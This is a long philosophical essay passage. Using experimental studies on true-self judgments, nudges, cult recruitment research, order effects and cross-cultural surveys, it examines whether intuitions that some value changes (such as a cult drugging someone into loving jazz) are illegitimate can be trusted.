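In 1848, an accident drove an iron rod through the head of railway worker Phineas Gage. According to the usual story, which some historians dispute, he became so much crueller that friends and family said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have cited the case as evidence that a large enough change of character seems to turn someone into a different person. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) suspected that people would react differently to an equally large change for the better.

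He gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people before the accident, and is extremely cruel and enjoys harming them afterward. In the other, he starts out cruel and ends up kind. Participants then read that Art thinks Phineas is still the same person, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind (*d* = 0.36). Both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint, so the direction of change seems to have affected how confident people were more than which side they took.

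Tobia found a similar difference (*d* = 0.40) using a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. Years later he does ask. In Tobia's reversed version, the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. Participants were more inclined to say that the older man was the same person, and that he could release his wife from her promise, when he had become more generous.

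Tobia, in *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, describes an experiment closer to a question about entitlement. John lets researchers collect his brain scans, genetic material and memories, on the understanding that only he can ask them to destroy the data. After a car accident, surgeons transplant part of another brain into his. He wakes up either much crueller or much kinder than before, dislikes the research about his former self, and asks the laboratory to destroy the data. Participants were less willing to agree that he was still John and could have the data destroyed when he had become crueller. The average was 3.80 for the crueller John and 2.77 for the kinder one, again on a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean more disagreement (*d* = 0.52). But a single question covered both his identity and his rights, so we can't tell whether people had a separate view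 about his rights.

Unlike Lee and Feldman, Tobia told participants what caused the changes in Phineas and John, and kept the cause the same in both versions. So the difference is hard to explain by anything participants imagined about the process. But he couldn't vary the result alone, because a man can only become cruel if he wasn't cruel before. Participants may have been reacting partly to the loss of a kind man. Heiphetz (2018) notes that Tobia's work tested changes in characteristics such as cruelty and kindness, not in beliefs. That matters less here, since a man who comes to enjoy helping people has probably come to care about them too.

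### Authentic and legitimate changes

None of these participants judged whether a change was legitimate. People may think the kinder Phineas is the real Phineas, but many of them would presumably be appalled if a surgeon had deliberately changed him without asking. Conversely, participants in Lee and Feldman's study attributed only 37 per cent of the neutral changes to the true self, but they probably saw nothing wrong with how the other people had come to prefer cats. So we can't use the effect sizes in this research to estimate how much people's approval of a value affects their judgments of legitimacy.

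Approval could still influence those judgments. Ammann's criterion depends on how far a person determined the change herself. If a reader takes "herself" to mean her true self, and thinks that true selves are good, he will see more self-determination in changes he admires. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, argue that beliefs about the true self similarly influence whether people call someone happy, weak-willed or blameworthy, and what they think that person values. The last effect is a particular problem for studies of value change, because a reader who doubts that the manipulated Sally really values killing may not think her values have changed at all.

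### Nudges for a cause one supports

In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions* (2017), Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers asked 462 American adults to judge methods of influence directly. Participants read neutral descriptions of five nudges, including automatic enrolment, which signs people up for a programme unless they opt out. Most descriptions came with a randomly chosen example of how a government might use the nudge. Some examples had a liberal aim, such as getting more poor people to claim food stamps, and others had a conservative one, such as getting more rich people to claim tax breaks.

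The researchers told participants to put the example aside and judge the nudge as a general approach to public policy. Participants rated how far they supported and opposed it, and how ethical, unethical, coercive and manipulative it was. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score. They estimated that very liberal participants would score a nudge 0.62 standard deviations higher with a liberal example than with a conservative one. Very conservative participants would score it 0.26 standard deviations higher with a conservative example. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread of scores.)

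In a second study, 355 adults read about a real law that encouraged automatic enrolment in pension plans. Some were told that the Bush administration had enforced it, and others that the Obama administration had, both of which were true. Again people preferred the nudge when their own side was using it, but the result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the researchers included people who already knew about the law. Experience in government didn't seem to prevent this bias, which also appeared among 107 senior officials. There were signs of it among 48 city mayors, but that sample was too small to be conclusive.

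This is closer to the worry about legitimacy than the research on the true self is. Even with clear instructions to ignore the method's aim, participants found the same method more coercive and manipulative when they disliked the aim. So it would not be enough to tell people to ignore the new value when they judge how someone acquired it.

But people were judging more than the aim. When Tannenbaum and colleagues removed the partisan example or the name of the administration, liberals and conservatives rated the nudges about equally. Participants with more libertarian views tended to rate all the nudges lower, which suggests that they objected to the method. Libertarian views had a weaker influence on ratings (a correlation of −0.10) than attitudes to the aim did (0.30). The researchers also cite surveys in which people rated bans and mandates considerably lower than automatic enrolment, even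 when the bans and mandates served more popular aims. If people judged only by results, they should have rated those bans and mandates higher.

### Crossing process with result

Taylor and Maranges's study of Sally, and Specker and colleagues' study of bullying, also found that process had an effect when the result was meant to be the same. Even judgments about the true self depend partly on process, as Sripada's study of Bill showed. In *Outsourcing the deep self*, Björnsson uses a study of his own to argue that people's doubts about whether the killing reflected the real Bill come largely from the belief that something outside his control ultimately explains it.

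Both the process and the result can affect people's judgments, so a study needs to vary them separately. The simplest design uses four stories about a woman who has never thought much about refugees. In two of the stories, she spends months reading about refugees and talking to people with different views, and she can stop whenever she likes. She comes to care about refugees in one story and to despise them in the other. In the remaining two stories, a group keeps her awake for three nights and drugs her tea until she cares about refugees in one and despises them in the other. Each participant reads one story and rates how acceptable the change was, from 0 to 100.

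Here are two invented sets of average ratings:

| Story | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection leads to a good value | 85 | 85 |
| Reflection leads to a bad value | 55 | 35 |
| Coercion leads to a good value | 45 | 80 |
| Coercion leads to a bad value | 15 | 20 |

The effect of process is the average of the two ratings for reflection minus the average of the two for coercion. In Town A, this is 70 − 30 = 40 points. The effect of the result is the average of the two ratings for the good value minus the average of the two for the bad one, which is 65 − 35 = 30 points in Town A. In Town B, the effect of process is 60 − 50 = 10 points and the effect of the result is 82.5 − 27.5 = 55 points.

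People in Town A rate reflection that leads to a bad value above coercion that leads to a good one, by 55 to 45, while people in Town B rate the coercion higher, by 80 to 35. The reflection rating minus the coercion rating in these two stories always equals the effect of process minus the effect of the result: 55 − 45 = 40 − 30 in Town A, and 35 − 80 = 10 − 55 in Town B. A researcher who compared only reflection leading to a good value with coercion leading to a bad one would find a gap of 70 points in Town A and 65 in Town B, and might conclude that the towns think alike.

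The sizes of the two effects, however, depend on what the researcher puts in the stories, so Town A's figures don't show that people care more about process than about results in general. The effect of the result would probably grow if the bad value were a wish to murder refugees, and the effect of process would probably shrink if the group only nagged the woman for three days.

For Ammann's purposes, it matters more whether process makes a difference for each value separately. In Town A, people rate reflection 40 points above coercion for both values. In Town B, the difference is 5 points for the good value and 15 for the bad one, so people there barely object to coercion that makes someone kinder. An average across both values can hide the fact that process matters for only one of them. If people gave 80 to reflection leading to a good value and 20 to each of the other three stories, the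 average effect of process would be 30 points, but process would make no difference when the value was bad.

People can be influenced by the result without being biased. The researcher asked how acceptable the change was overall, so Town A's 30 points may just mean that people counted the new value as part of their verdict. If the researcher had asked people to judge only how the woman came to change, the same 30 points would suggest that their opinion of the result was affecting their judgment of the process, as it did for participants judging nudges.

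A researcher could also choose a value that divides people, such as wanting stricter or looser gun laws, so that the same story has a good result for some participants and a bad one for others. If participants condemned the drugged tea only when it produced the view they opposed, the obvious explanation would be their own views about guns. If the process affected the judgments of people on both sides, for both values, that would be much better support for the claim that people apply Ammann's distinction whatever the new value is.

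### Whether jazz avoids the problem

Ammann can rightly reply that this worry doesn't apply to her own pair, because hardly anyone has strong moral feelings about jazz. Daniel and Elsa also both end up loving jazz, so even hating it would give a reader no reason to judge the two differently.

But the same neutrality makes the jazz pair a poor guide to how people judge values they care about. Readers have no stake in Elsa's taste in music, so no strong opinion about jazz competes with their dislike of coercion. People in Town B might therefore condemn the cult as firmly as people in Town A do. The two towns would differ only if they cared about the new value. Lee and Feldman's results also give some reason to expect neutral changes to be a special case, since participants were less likely to attribute them to the true self than to attribute good or bad ones to it.

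Most real disputes about how someone came to hold a value are about religion, politics or morality. A father might be disgusted by what the cult did to Elsa and still be grateful to a summer camp that used the same methods to bring his daughter back to the family's faith. We couldn't tell from his opinion of the jazz stories whether the camp would leave him disgusted or grateful.

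## Checking whether the intuitions can be trusted

Even if a well-designed survey found that 95 per cent of people objected to what the cult did to Elsa, whether or not they approved of her new value, those people could still be wrong. Widespread agreement is good evidence only if people reached their verdicts somewhat independently. If five people each have a 30 per cent chance of misjudging a case, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all five misjudge it is 0.3⁵, or about a quarter of 1 per cent. But if all five take their opinion from the same film, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the film is misleading, the chance that all five are wrong is also 30 per cent.

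A critic of Ammann can therefore accept that nearly everyone condemns Elsa's change and still look for a shared source of error. Readers may be relying on a stereotype of cults. They may be reacting to something morally irrelevant, such as which story they read first. Or they may be judging Elsa by a standard they don't apply to themselves.

### How many people cults keep

Readers are likely to assume that Elsa's cult usually succeeds with its members. In a comment on Ammann's essay, one reader objected that real cults are bad at keeping people, and that keeping 1 per cent would be a good result.

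The commenter gave no source, but sociologists have studied the question. The best-known figures concern the Unification Church, or Moonies. In the 1970s many people in Britain and America believed that it brainwashed its recruits. Barker (2011), a sociologist at the London School of Economics, describes her investigation of this belief in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*. She lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed randomly chosen members, usually for eight hours or more. She also followed over a thousand people who attended its residential workshops in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. She concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

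*Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book on the church, gives slightly more detail. About 10 per cent of the people who went to a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later, which is 40 per cent of those who joined. Both the 4 per cent and the 40 per cent are higher than the commenter's figure, but far below 100 per cent.

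An American study from around the same time had similar results. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested people during a 21-day series of workshops run by the same church. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, and only 9 per cent eventually joined. According to Barker the study had 104 people, so about nine joined. That is too few to support firm conclusions about what converts are like. But those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later, which suggests the result depended partly on who came to the workshop.

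One can object to the recruitment methods even if nine guests in ten go home unaffected. Sexton reports that the hosts smothered their guests with insincere affection, never left them alone, gave them no time to reflect and withheld important information about the church. Eighteen per cent of American members admitted that they learned only after joining that it was Moon's church. A recruit who doesn't know which church he is joining has less control over what happens to him, however likely he is to leave.

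### The dispute over brainwashing

In *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, Barker (1986) reports that scholars who thought cults brainwashed their members tended to be psychologists or psychiatrists, while sociologists tended to dismiss the idea, with a few exceptions on each side. She complains that supporters of the idea rarely studied current members. They relied on former members, especially those whose families had hired "deprogrammers" to seize and hold them until they renounced the group. People who had left on their own were considerably less critical of their groups.

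Anthony and Robbins (2004), in *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements*, reject the theory that outside forces overwhelm a passive convert, whose own sympathies hardly matter. They say that most scholars who have researched the question think their results contradict this theory. In their view, it doesn't even fit the American prisoners in the Korean War, whose treatment did much to popularise the idea of brainwashing. A 1956 review found that the prisoners who embraced their captors' ideas, and did not just comply, had been somewhat sympathetic to those ideas beforehand. *Psychiatric Testimony in "Cult" Litigation* (1987) raises a different doubt about using such cases, because the reported victims of brainwashing had usually been captives, whereas the people suing cults had joined them voluntarily.

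Zablocki (2005), a sociologist on the other side, defends a narrower theory of brainwashing. He uses it to explain how some existing members of cults become so obedient that they follow orders even when nobody is watching. He doesn't use it to explain recruitment, because he thinks recruits are easy to find. In his account, the group attacks the member's old identity, demands repeated confessions, and alternates between giving and withholding affection. By the end, the member may panic at the thought of leaving. Zablocki suggests measuring how hard it is to leave by the bribe it would take, so leaving is easier for someone who would go for $1,000 than for someone who would want a million. His earlier paper, *Exit Cost Analysis*, treats brainwashing as only one possible reason that leaving is hard.

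Zablocki agrees with Edgar Schein, who studied Chinese communist indoctrination, that a brainwashed person is fully conscious and mentally intact, not a robot. He also says the theory doesn't require anyone to lose free will. Because he defines brainwashing by what the group does to the member, a group can attempt it and fail.

Barker's workshop figures are therefore only weak evidence against Zablocki's theory, since most of the people she followed never became members. Most members left within two years, which is stronger evidence against the theory because it limits how many of them the church can have trapped. But a small group of members may still have found it extremely hard to leave.

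In a memorandum to a task force on deceptive methods of persuasion, a board of the American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour. One outside reviewer had written that the word "brainwashing" doesn't explain anything, and another that no good, hard data existed. But the board took no position on theories of brainwashing, saying that it didn't have enough information to do so. Some writers still think that the association settled the dispute. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a claim, based on this memorandum, that psychologists and sociologists of religion almost unanimously reject these theories and that the association declared them unscientific in 1987.

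Elsa's story fits Zablocki's account better than the popular one, because Ammann objects mainly to Elsa's later inability to change course. But a change of values isn't wrong just because it is hard to reverse. Once Daniel loves jazz, he too might want a great deal of money to give it up, and most happily married people would want a great deal to leave their spouses. If the difficulty of leaving the cult matters, then how the cult made it difficult must matter too.

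### An invented cult

Ammann can reply that Elsa's cult is invented, so the example only needs it to be possible for a cult to do this to somebody, even if most cults would fail. None of the research shows that it is impossible. This reply answers the commenter's objection logically, but a reader may feel sure about an invented case because of false beliefs about real cases.

There is some evidence that people judge cults by reputation. In January 1979, two months after more than 900 followers of Jim Jones died at Jonestown in Guyana, researchers asked residents of Washington, DC, for their opinions of various religious movements. Barker reports that one of the movements did not exist. One person in ten claimed to have heard of it, and over a quarter viewed it unfavourably. So at least about 15 per cent disliked a group they didn't claim to have heard of. They can only have been judging it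 by its name or by the other groups on the list.

Knowing how the story ends may further distort readers' intuitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes work by Kneer and Machery on why people judge a drunk driver who has an accident more negligent than one who gets home safely. Kneer and Machery attribute the difference to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was once we know it happened. Readers of Elsa's story know that she came to love jazz, so they may overestimate how likely the cult was to succeed with her.

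We can test how much this matters by supposing that Elsa's cult has Barker's success rate. A hundred people accept an invitation to a free weekend in the country. The hosts don't say that they belong to a society devoted to jazz. They flatter the guests, keep them company from breakfast until midnight, and play records the whole time. Ninety guests go home and think no more about it. Ten join the society, and two years later four of them are still members, including Elsa, who loves jazz.

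Many readers would still object to the concealment and the constant company, but probably less strongly than they object to the original cult. This may be partly because Elsa now seems to have contributed something herself, since the same weekend had no effect on ninety other people. But her different response doesn't show that she did, just as the one patient in ten who responds to a drug may only have a body that processes it differently. If people's objections weaken when they hear that most guests were unaffected, some of their original confidence came from a belief about how powerful cults are. A writer who used Elsa's story to condemn a real group would first have to check whether the group had anything like that power.

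### Which story comes first

The negative program in experimental philosophy uses experiments to cast doubt on intuitions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers in this program have argued that moral intuitions are affected by things that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which people read the cases. Others have found that intuitions differ between groups, such as richer and poorer people, which raises a separate problem.

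Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether training in philosophy protects people from order effects. In studies published in 2012 and 2015, they had professional philosophers and other people judge moral puzzles in different orders. The order influenced the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's. In the 2012 study, it also influenced which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In the 2015 study, asking people to pause and consider other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effect.

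This is a concern for anyone who draws a principle from a sequence of examples. Ammann presents Daniel first, then Elsa, then Finley, whose recommender system led him to jazz. After reading about the drugs and coercive persuasion in Elsa's case, readers may find a few weeks of videos fairly harmless. If they had read about Finley right after Daniel, who listened patiently, Finley's passive watching might have worried them more. Daniel's and Elsa's cases could also affect each other, because a man who goes to concerts may look especially independent next to a woman in a cult.

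Researchers can easily test for order effects by randomizing the order of the stories, and avoid them by using only each person's response to the first story they read. A philosopher who thinks up the cases herself can't do either, because she has usually thought about Daniel many times before she asks whether Elsa's change was legitimate.

### When everyone does it

People's intuitions may also depend on how common a practice is. In the seventeenth century, Sultan Murad IV banned coffee-drinking in public in the Ottoman capital because he thought it threatened social order. Hardly anyone now thinks drinking coffee is wrong. Martín, Rueda and colleagues use this example in *Normality and the treatment-enhancement distinction* to ask whether a practice can come to seem acceptable because many people have taken it up. They cite earlier economic-game studies in which people judged both selfish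 and generous behaviour to be morally better when it was common.

In their second experiment, 501 Spanish speakers read about a medical intervention, such as a new drug that improves concentration. Some read about a patient who used it to treat a disorder, and others about a healthy person who used it to improve normal abilities. The researchers also varied what share of the people who might benefit were already using it, from 10–20 per cent in the lowest condition to 80–90 per cent in the highest. Participants then rated the person's decision and a policy of legalising the intervention on scales from 0 to 10.

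Average approval was 8.35 for treatment and 6.91 for improving normal abilities. Popularity did not significantly affect approval of treatment, but it slightly raised approval of improving normal abilities, with an average correlation of 0.16. In an exploratory analysis, most of that increase came as use rose towards half of the people who might benefit, and approval changed little beyond that point.

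Popularity may be somewhat relevant. Martín and colleagues suggest that people might take a drug's popularity as a sign that it is safe, or think it is less unfair when more people use it. Participants were told that the drug in the story was completely safe, but the study of the bully's pill showed that participants don't always believe such assurances.

### Whether effects of this size could save the cult

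A correlation of 0.16 means that popularity accounted for less than 3 per cent of the variation in approval. The three levels of popularity were centred on about 15, 50 and 85 per cent, so the highest was about 2.4 standard deviations above the lowest. Multiplying 2.4 by 0.16 gives a shift in approval of about 0.4 standard deviations between those two levels.

Suppose people rate how acceptable a change of values is on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If popularity had the same effect here, changing a practice from rare to common would raise the average rating by about 8 points. If everyone's rating rose by that amount, someone who gave Elsa's change a 15 would then give it a 23, which is still a firm condemnation. Only people who had started between 42 and 50 would cross the midpoint. There may be hardly anyone in that range for Elsa, but for Finley there could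 be enough to turn a minority into a majority.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either effect on judgments of legitimacy. Small effects of this kind matter most where opinion is already divided, as do order effects. Ammann can reasonably say that she chose Elsa's case because it is clear-cut.

This reply is less secure than it looks, because the experiment may understate the effect of commonness. Participants only read a sentence or two about how many people used a drug. Growing up in a country where everyone took it, and being given it by their own parents, might have affected them much more, and we can't tell from the experiment how much more. If every sixteen-year-old spent a month in a camp that used the cult's methods to instil a love of music, many adults might remember the camp fondly and see nothing wrong with it.

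### Seeing influence in other people

The psychologists Emily Pronin, Jonah Berger and Sarah Molouki found in 2007 that people think others are more easily influenced by the crowd than they are themselves. They proposed that we judge whether we are conforming by examining our own thoughts, where we find reasons but no wish to be like everybody else, while we judge other people by their behavior, which we see matches what everybody else does.

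If this carries over to changes in values, people will tend to think their own changes were like Daniel's and other people's were like Elsa's. A man who took up jazz at university, where all his friends listened to it, may remember only how he gradually came to appreciate the music. He may think his nephew, who took up techno in the same way, is just copying his friends.

The argument about the Unification Church followed a similar pattern. Barker found that members insisted they had joined entirely by free choice, while newspapers and the public talked of mind control. She thought neither extreme was likely to be right. The opponents of cults were also selective about whose methods they condemned. Deprogrammers kidnapped adults, locked them up and tried to change their convictions, sometimes for fees of tens of thousands of dollars or pounds. In 1987 a court convicted a committee member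 of a British anti-cult group of kidnapping and injuring a 32-year-old Scientologist. In the Washington survey, almost a third of respondents said they were willing to see cult members forced to rejoin their families, presumably including some who objected to cults for taking away people's freedom.

A defender of the distinction can fairly reply that these people applied it badly, which doesn't mean it doesn't exist. Anyone who calls the deprogrammers hypocrites must think that kidnapping someone to change his beliefs is wrong whether a family or a cult does it, and so already accepts a standard that covers both. The jazz stories also seem safe from this bias, because neither Daniel nor Elsa is the reader.

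The second part of this reply is weaker than the first because of how Ammann tells the stories. She describes Daniel's change largely through his boredom, his inkling and his growing appreciation, but she describes Elsa's through what the cult does and never mentions what Elsa thought or felt. So readers judge Daniel by his reasons, much as they judge themselves, and Elsa by the forces acting on her, as they judge other people.

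One could reverse this. Elsa is lonely, and at her first meeting she hears a saxophone solo that makes her want to understand what everybody else in the room seems to understand. The long nights exhaust her and the drugs frighten her, but one morning she can follow every instrument and starts to cry. Daniel spends several weeks of late nights in dark basements with a friend who is a passionate devotee of jazz. The people around him all share his friend's enthusiasm, and most of them are drinking. By the end he is a devotee too.

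Both versions add details, but none of them contradicts the original stories. If readers still object to Elsa's change and not to Daniel's, their verdicts don't depend on whose thoughts they can see. If the gap between the two verdicts narrows a lot, the original pair was partly measuring sympathy for the character the narrator favours. Elsa's story still includes the drugs and the pressure, so the gap is unlikely to disappear.

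### The debunking argument

Philosophers call it debunking when someone attacks a belief by explaining where it came from. Against the verdict on Elsa, the argument would go like this:

1. The main evidence that Elsa's change was illegitimate is that almost everyone who reads her story thinks so.
2. People think so because of a stereotype of cults, the way Ammann presents the case, and a tendency to see others as more easily influenced than themselves.
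3. These causes would have led people to the same verdict even if there had been nothing illegitimate about the change.
4. If people would have reached a verdict whether or not it was true, the fact that they reached it is no evidence that it is true.
5. Therefore, the widespread agreement about Elsa is no evidence that her change was illegitimate.

The argument leaves open whether Elsa's change was legitimate. A man who believes it is raining because a stopped barometer points to "rain" has no good reason for his belief, but the belief may still be true.

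The fourth premise is hard to deny, and we can also state it in terms of probability. Suppose that if Elsa's change was illegitimate, there is a 95 per cent chance that most people would condemn it. How strongly their condemnation supports the view that it was illegitimate depends on how likely they would be to condemn it if it was legitimate. The following figures are for someone who initially thought both possibilities were equally likely.

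| Chance that most people would condemn a legitimate change | How confident their verdict should make us that it was illegitimate |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 76 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 50 per cent |

Each figure in the second column is 0.95 divided by the sum of 0.95 and the chance in the first column. The debunking argument works only if the last row is accurate. In that row, people would condemn the change just as readily either way, so their verdict provides no evidence. In the middle row, bias is common enough to be worrying, but the verdict is still useful evidence.

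The research doesn't come close to establishing the last row. It shows that people have prejudices about cults and that order and popularity can influence moral judgments, but the second premise is that such influences explain the verdict on Elsa. An obvious rival explanation is that people object to drugging and pressuring someone until she changes her mind. The cult stereotype is the most serious worry, because nobody has measured how much it contributes. Comparing the original Elsa story with the country weekend version would give some idea, although the two differ in more than the success rate.

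### Whether anyone can check a moral intuition

Some philosophers would resist the argument more generally, because we can't check moral intuitions independently, as we can check a thermometer by seeing whether water freezes when it reads zero. Every way of finding out what is right or wrong relies on moral judgment somewhere. So the critic can't point to a record of past mistakes to show that intuitions are unreliable.

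But the defender can't point to a record of successes either, so neither side gains an advantage. Some mistakes can also be detected without an independent check. Suppose most readers approve of Finley's change when they read about it after Elsa's, but most disapprove when they read about it after Daniel's. The facts about Finley are the same each time, so one majority must be wrong, even if nobody can say which. Beliefs about cults are also factual, so Barker could check them by counting who stayed.

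If the critic distrusts all moral intuitions, she has a different problem. Her argument assumes that the order of the stories is morally irrelevant, and that it is unfair to excuse in oneself what one condemns in others. Most people could defend these judgments only by saying that they seem obviously right. If she rejects every judgment of that kind, she loses the premises of her own argument.

Most critics are more selective than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the philosopher Peter Singer, who discounts the intuition that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results, arguing that it comes from an emotional aversion to harming people. But he still relies on intuitions that favour judging acts by their consequences. One can dispute whether those have a better origin, but trusting some intuitions more than others is not self-defeating.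 Nor is it self-defeating for a critic to distrust only what people say about cults.

### Reflective equilibrium

If we should neither trust every verdict nor discard them all, we need a way to decide which to keep. The usual answer is a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. We start with verdicts about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Any verdict can be revised, and when one conflicts with a principle, we give up whichever seems less credible given everything else we believe, including the relevant facts. Rawls also advised leaving out judgments people make when they are frightened or upset, or stand to gain from the answer.

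Suppose a reader thinks Daniel's change was fine and Elsa's was not, and adopts the principle that a change is illegitimate if the person couldn't have stopped it. Then he considers the version in which Daniel books a six-week jazz cruise and can't get off. This seems fine to him, so he adds an exception for people who knew what they were choosing. But the exception also covers the version in which Elsa reads a full account of the cult's methods and joins because of them, and he still finds that case disturbing.

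He can narrow the exception or give up his verdict on this Elsa, and the evidence about bias can help him choose. If he realises that he has been picturing Jonestown, he has a reason to trust his discomfort less. If he pictures a comfortable house with kind members and is still disturbed that Elsa can't change her mind on the second day, he has a reason to narrow the exception. Perhaps advance consent should count for less when a group can keep someone from withdrawing it. He would then have to return to the cruise and ask how a ship at sea is different.

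The standard objection to this method is that people who start with prejudices can end up with consistent principles that preserve those prejudices. Someone who despises a religious minority can find a principle to explain why its converts must have been brainwashed. Learning how those converts joined might correct his prejudice, and so might considering cases that don't involve religion, but making his views consistent won't.

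It therefore helps to use cases in which different biases are likely to distort readers' judgments. Matt, whose love of climbing vanished overnight, was never involved with a cult, so a stereotype of cults can't explain why a reader objects to what happened to him. A horror of people tampering with brains might explain it, but Elsa's story involves no brain surgery. To debunk both verdicts, a critic would need either a separate explanation for each or a single bias that affects both.

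## Checking whether verdicts vary across cultures and over time

Most of the people whose verdicts have come up so far were Americans answering questions online in the past twenty years. If they share a bias because of where and when they grew up, comparing them with one another won't reveal it. Ammann's claim that most people would agree about Daniel and Elsa also covers people outside the United States.

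The worry that verdicts vary across cultures is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a story from Herodotus about the Persian emperor Darius. He asked some Greeks what price would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they said no price would. He then asked some Indians what would make them willing to burn theirs, and they cried out in horror. Herodotus concluded that custom is king of all.

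### Three things people could disagree about

The story proves less than Herodotus thought. Both groups apparently agreed that one must honour a dead father, but disagreed about how. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork in Native American communities, warned in 1952 that knowing moral opinions differ doesn't settle whether morality is relative. We also need to know whether the people who disagree have the same beliefs about the facts.

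People in different societies could disagree about value change in three ways:

- They could disagree about whether the process matters at all. In some societies, people might judge a change only by the new value.
- They could agree that it matters but draw the line in different places. One society might let parents pressure a grown son into a religion, and another might not.
- They could draw the line in the same place but classify a particular case differently. Two people who both object to bribing converts might disagree about whether a missionary's free meals are a bribe.

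Only disagreement about whether the distinction exists would defeat the claim that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, at least when the claim rests on what most people think. Countries set different ages of consent, for example, but they all accept that a person can be too young to consent. Disagreement about where to draw the line would limit what anyone could build on the distinction, because a criterion that fits American verdicts might not fit Indian or Russian ones. Disagreement about particular cases would make the distinction harder to apply.

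Unfortunately, the verdicts alone may not show which disagreement we are looking at. Here are invented percentages of people in three societies who find a change acceptable:

| Society | Daniel goes to concerts | His parents send him to a strict jazz teacher | A cult drugs him |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 5 |
| B | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| C | 90 | 85 | 85 |

People in Society C hardly distinguish between the processes. People in A and B both do, but they disagree about the teacher. Perhaps everyone in A and B thinks a change is fine if the pupil can quit, but people in B assume Daniel's parents would let him quit and people in A assume they wouldn't. In that case, they apply the same standard and disagree about what his parents would allow.

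### The true self in four countries

In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas and colleagues gave participants in Colombia, Singapore and Russia stories about people whose behaviour changes for better or worse. Newman and colleagues had already used these stories in America. Psychologists often say that Americans see themselves as separate individuals, while people in the other three countries see themselves more in terms of their relationships. The researchers checked this by asking participants to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am". The Americans described themselves in the most individual terms and the Russians in the least.

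The researchers analysed responses from 119 Americans, 204 Colombians, 102 Singaporeans and 126 Russians, after excluding people who failed an attention check. In all four countries, participants were more likely to say that someone's true self had caused a change if the change was morally good. The gap between good and bad changes did not differ significantly between countries, but how often people credited the true self did. Americans chose it for about 63 per cent of the good changes, Russians for 54, Singaporeans for 44 and Colombians for 42.

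The samples aren't well matched. The researchers recruited the Americans, whose average age was 36, through an online marketplace. They recruited the others, whose average age was between 21 and 25, at universities. They also excluded 68 of the 170 Singaporeans. With groups of this size, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the gaps are equal.

A contributor to Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* objected, more basically, that many anthropologists find the contrast between independent and interdependent cultures too vague to be worth discussing. In a reply there, the psychologist Nina Strohminger defended the claim that the idea of a true self appears in several cultures with very different notions of the self, but she granted that more data are needed to tell how robust it is.

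Even if the finding holds everywhere, it addresses Ammann's question no more directly than the American studies did, because the stories are the same. It does suggest that people outside America also let their opinion of a new value affect their ideas about where it came from. That is a reason to be cautious about surveys in Bogotá or Omsk, but it isn't evidence of what people there think of cults.

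### Open and hidden persuasion at the cinema

Research on nudges is more relevant because participants give their opinions about methods. *Behavioral Economics and Public Opinion* describes surveys in 18 countries between 2015 and 2018, with at least 1,000 people in each. Participants said whether they approved of 15 possible government policies.

Two of the policies happen to make a good pair. In one, the government requires cinemas to run public education messages that discourage smoking and overeating. In the other, it requires cinemas to show subliminal advertisements for the same purpose, which go by too quickly for anyone to be aware of them. The place, the audience and the aim are the same, but only the open messages give people a chance to notice the attempt and disagree with it. Reisch and Sunstein (2016), in *Do Europeans like nudges?*, report the percentage who approved of each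 in six countries:

| Country | Open messages | Hidden advertisements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 77 | 54 | 23 |
| United Kingdom | 67 | 49 | 18 |
| France | 66 | 40 | 26 |
| Germany | 63 | 42 | 21 |
| Hungary | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| Denmark | 35 | 25 | 10 |

The open messages were more popular in every country, although the difference in Hungary is small and may be due to chance. This is some evidence that people in several countries object to a hidden method even when an open one has the same aim.

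This result isn't evidence that most people accept the distinction. Each participant judged both policies, so the 26-point difference in France means that at least 26 per cent of people approved of the open messages and rejected the hidden advertisements. The exact share is 26 per cent plus the share who did the reverse. For it to be a majority, more than 24 per cent of French people would have to approve of hidden advertisements and reject open messages, which is hard to believe. In the other five countries, that share would have to be even larger.

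A yes-or-no question can also hide a distinction. A Dane who rejects the open messages because she thinks her diet is none of the government's business can't indicate that she thinks the hidden advertisements are much worse. So the small difference in Denmark doesn't show that Danes care less about methods than Italians do.

Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber (2017), in *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?*, put the same questions to people in eight more countries. They expected people to object to the subliminal advertisements. The results in Canada, Japan and Russia roughly matched this expectation, but majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved. The researchers found this puzzling and suggested two explanations. People in those four countries may see nothing especially troubling about subliminal advertising, which would mean that they draw the line elsewhere, or they may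 find it troubling but think that better health justifies it.

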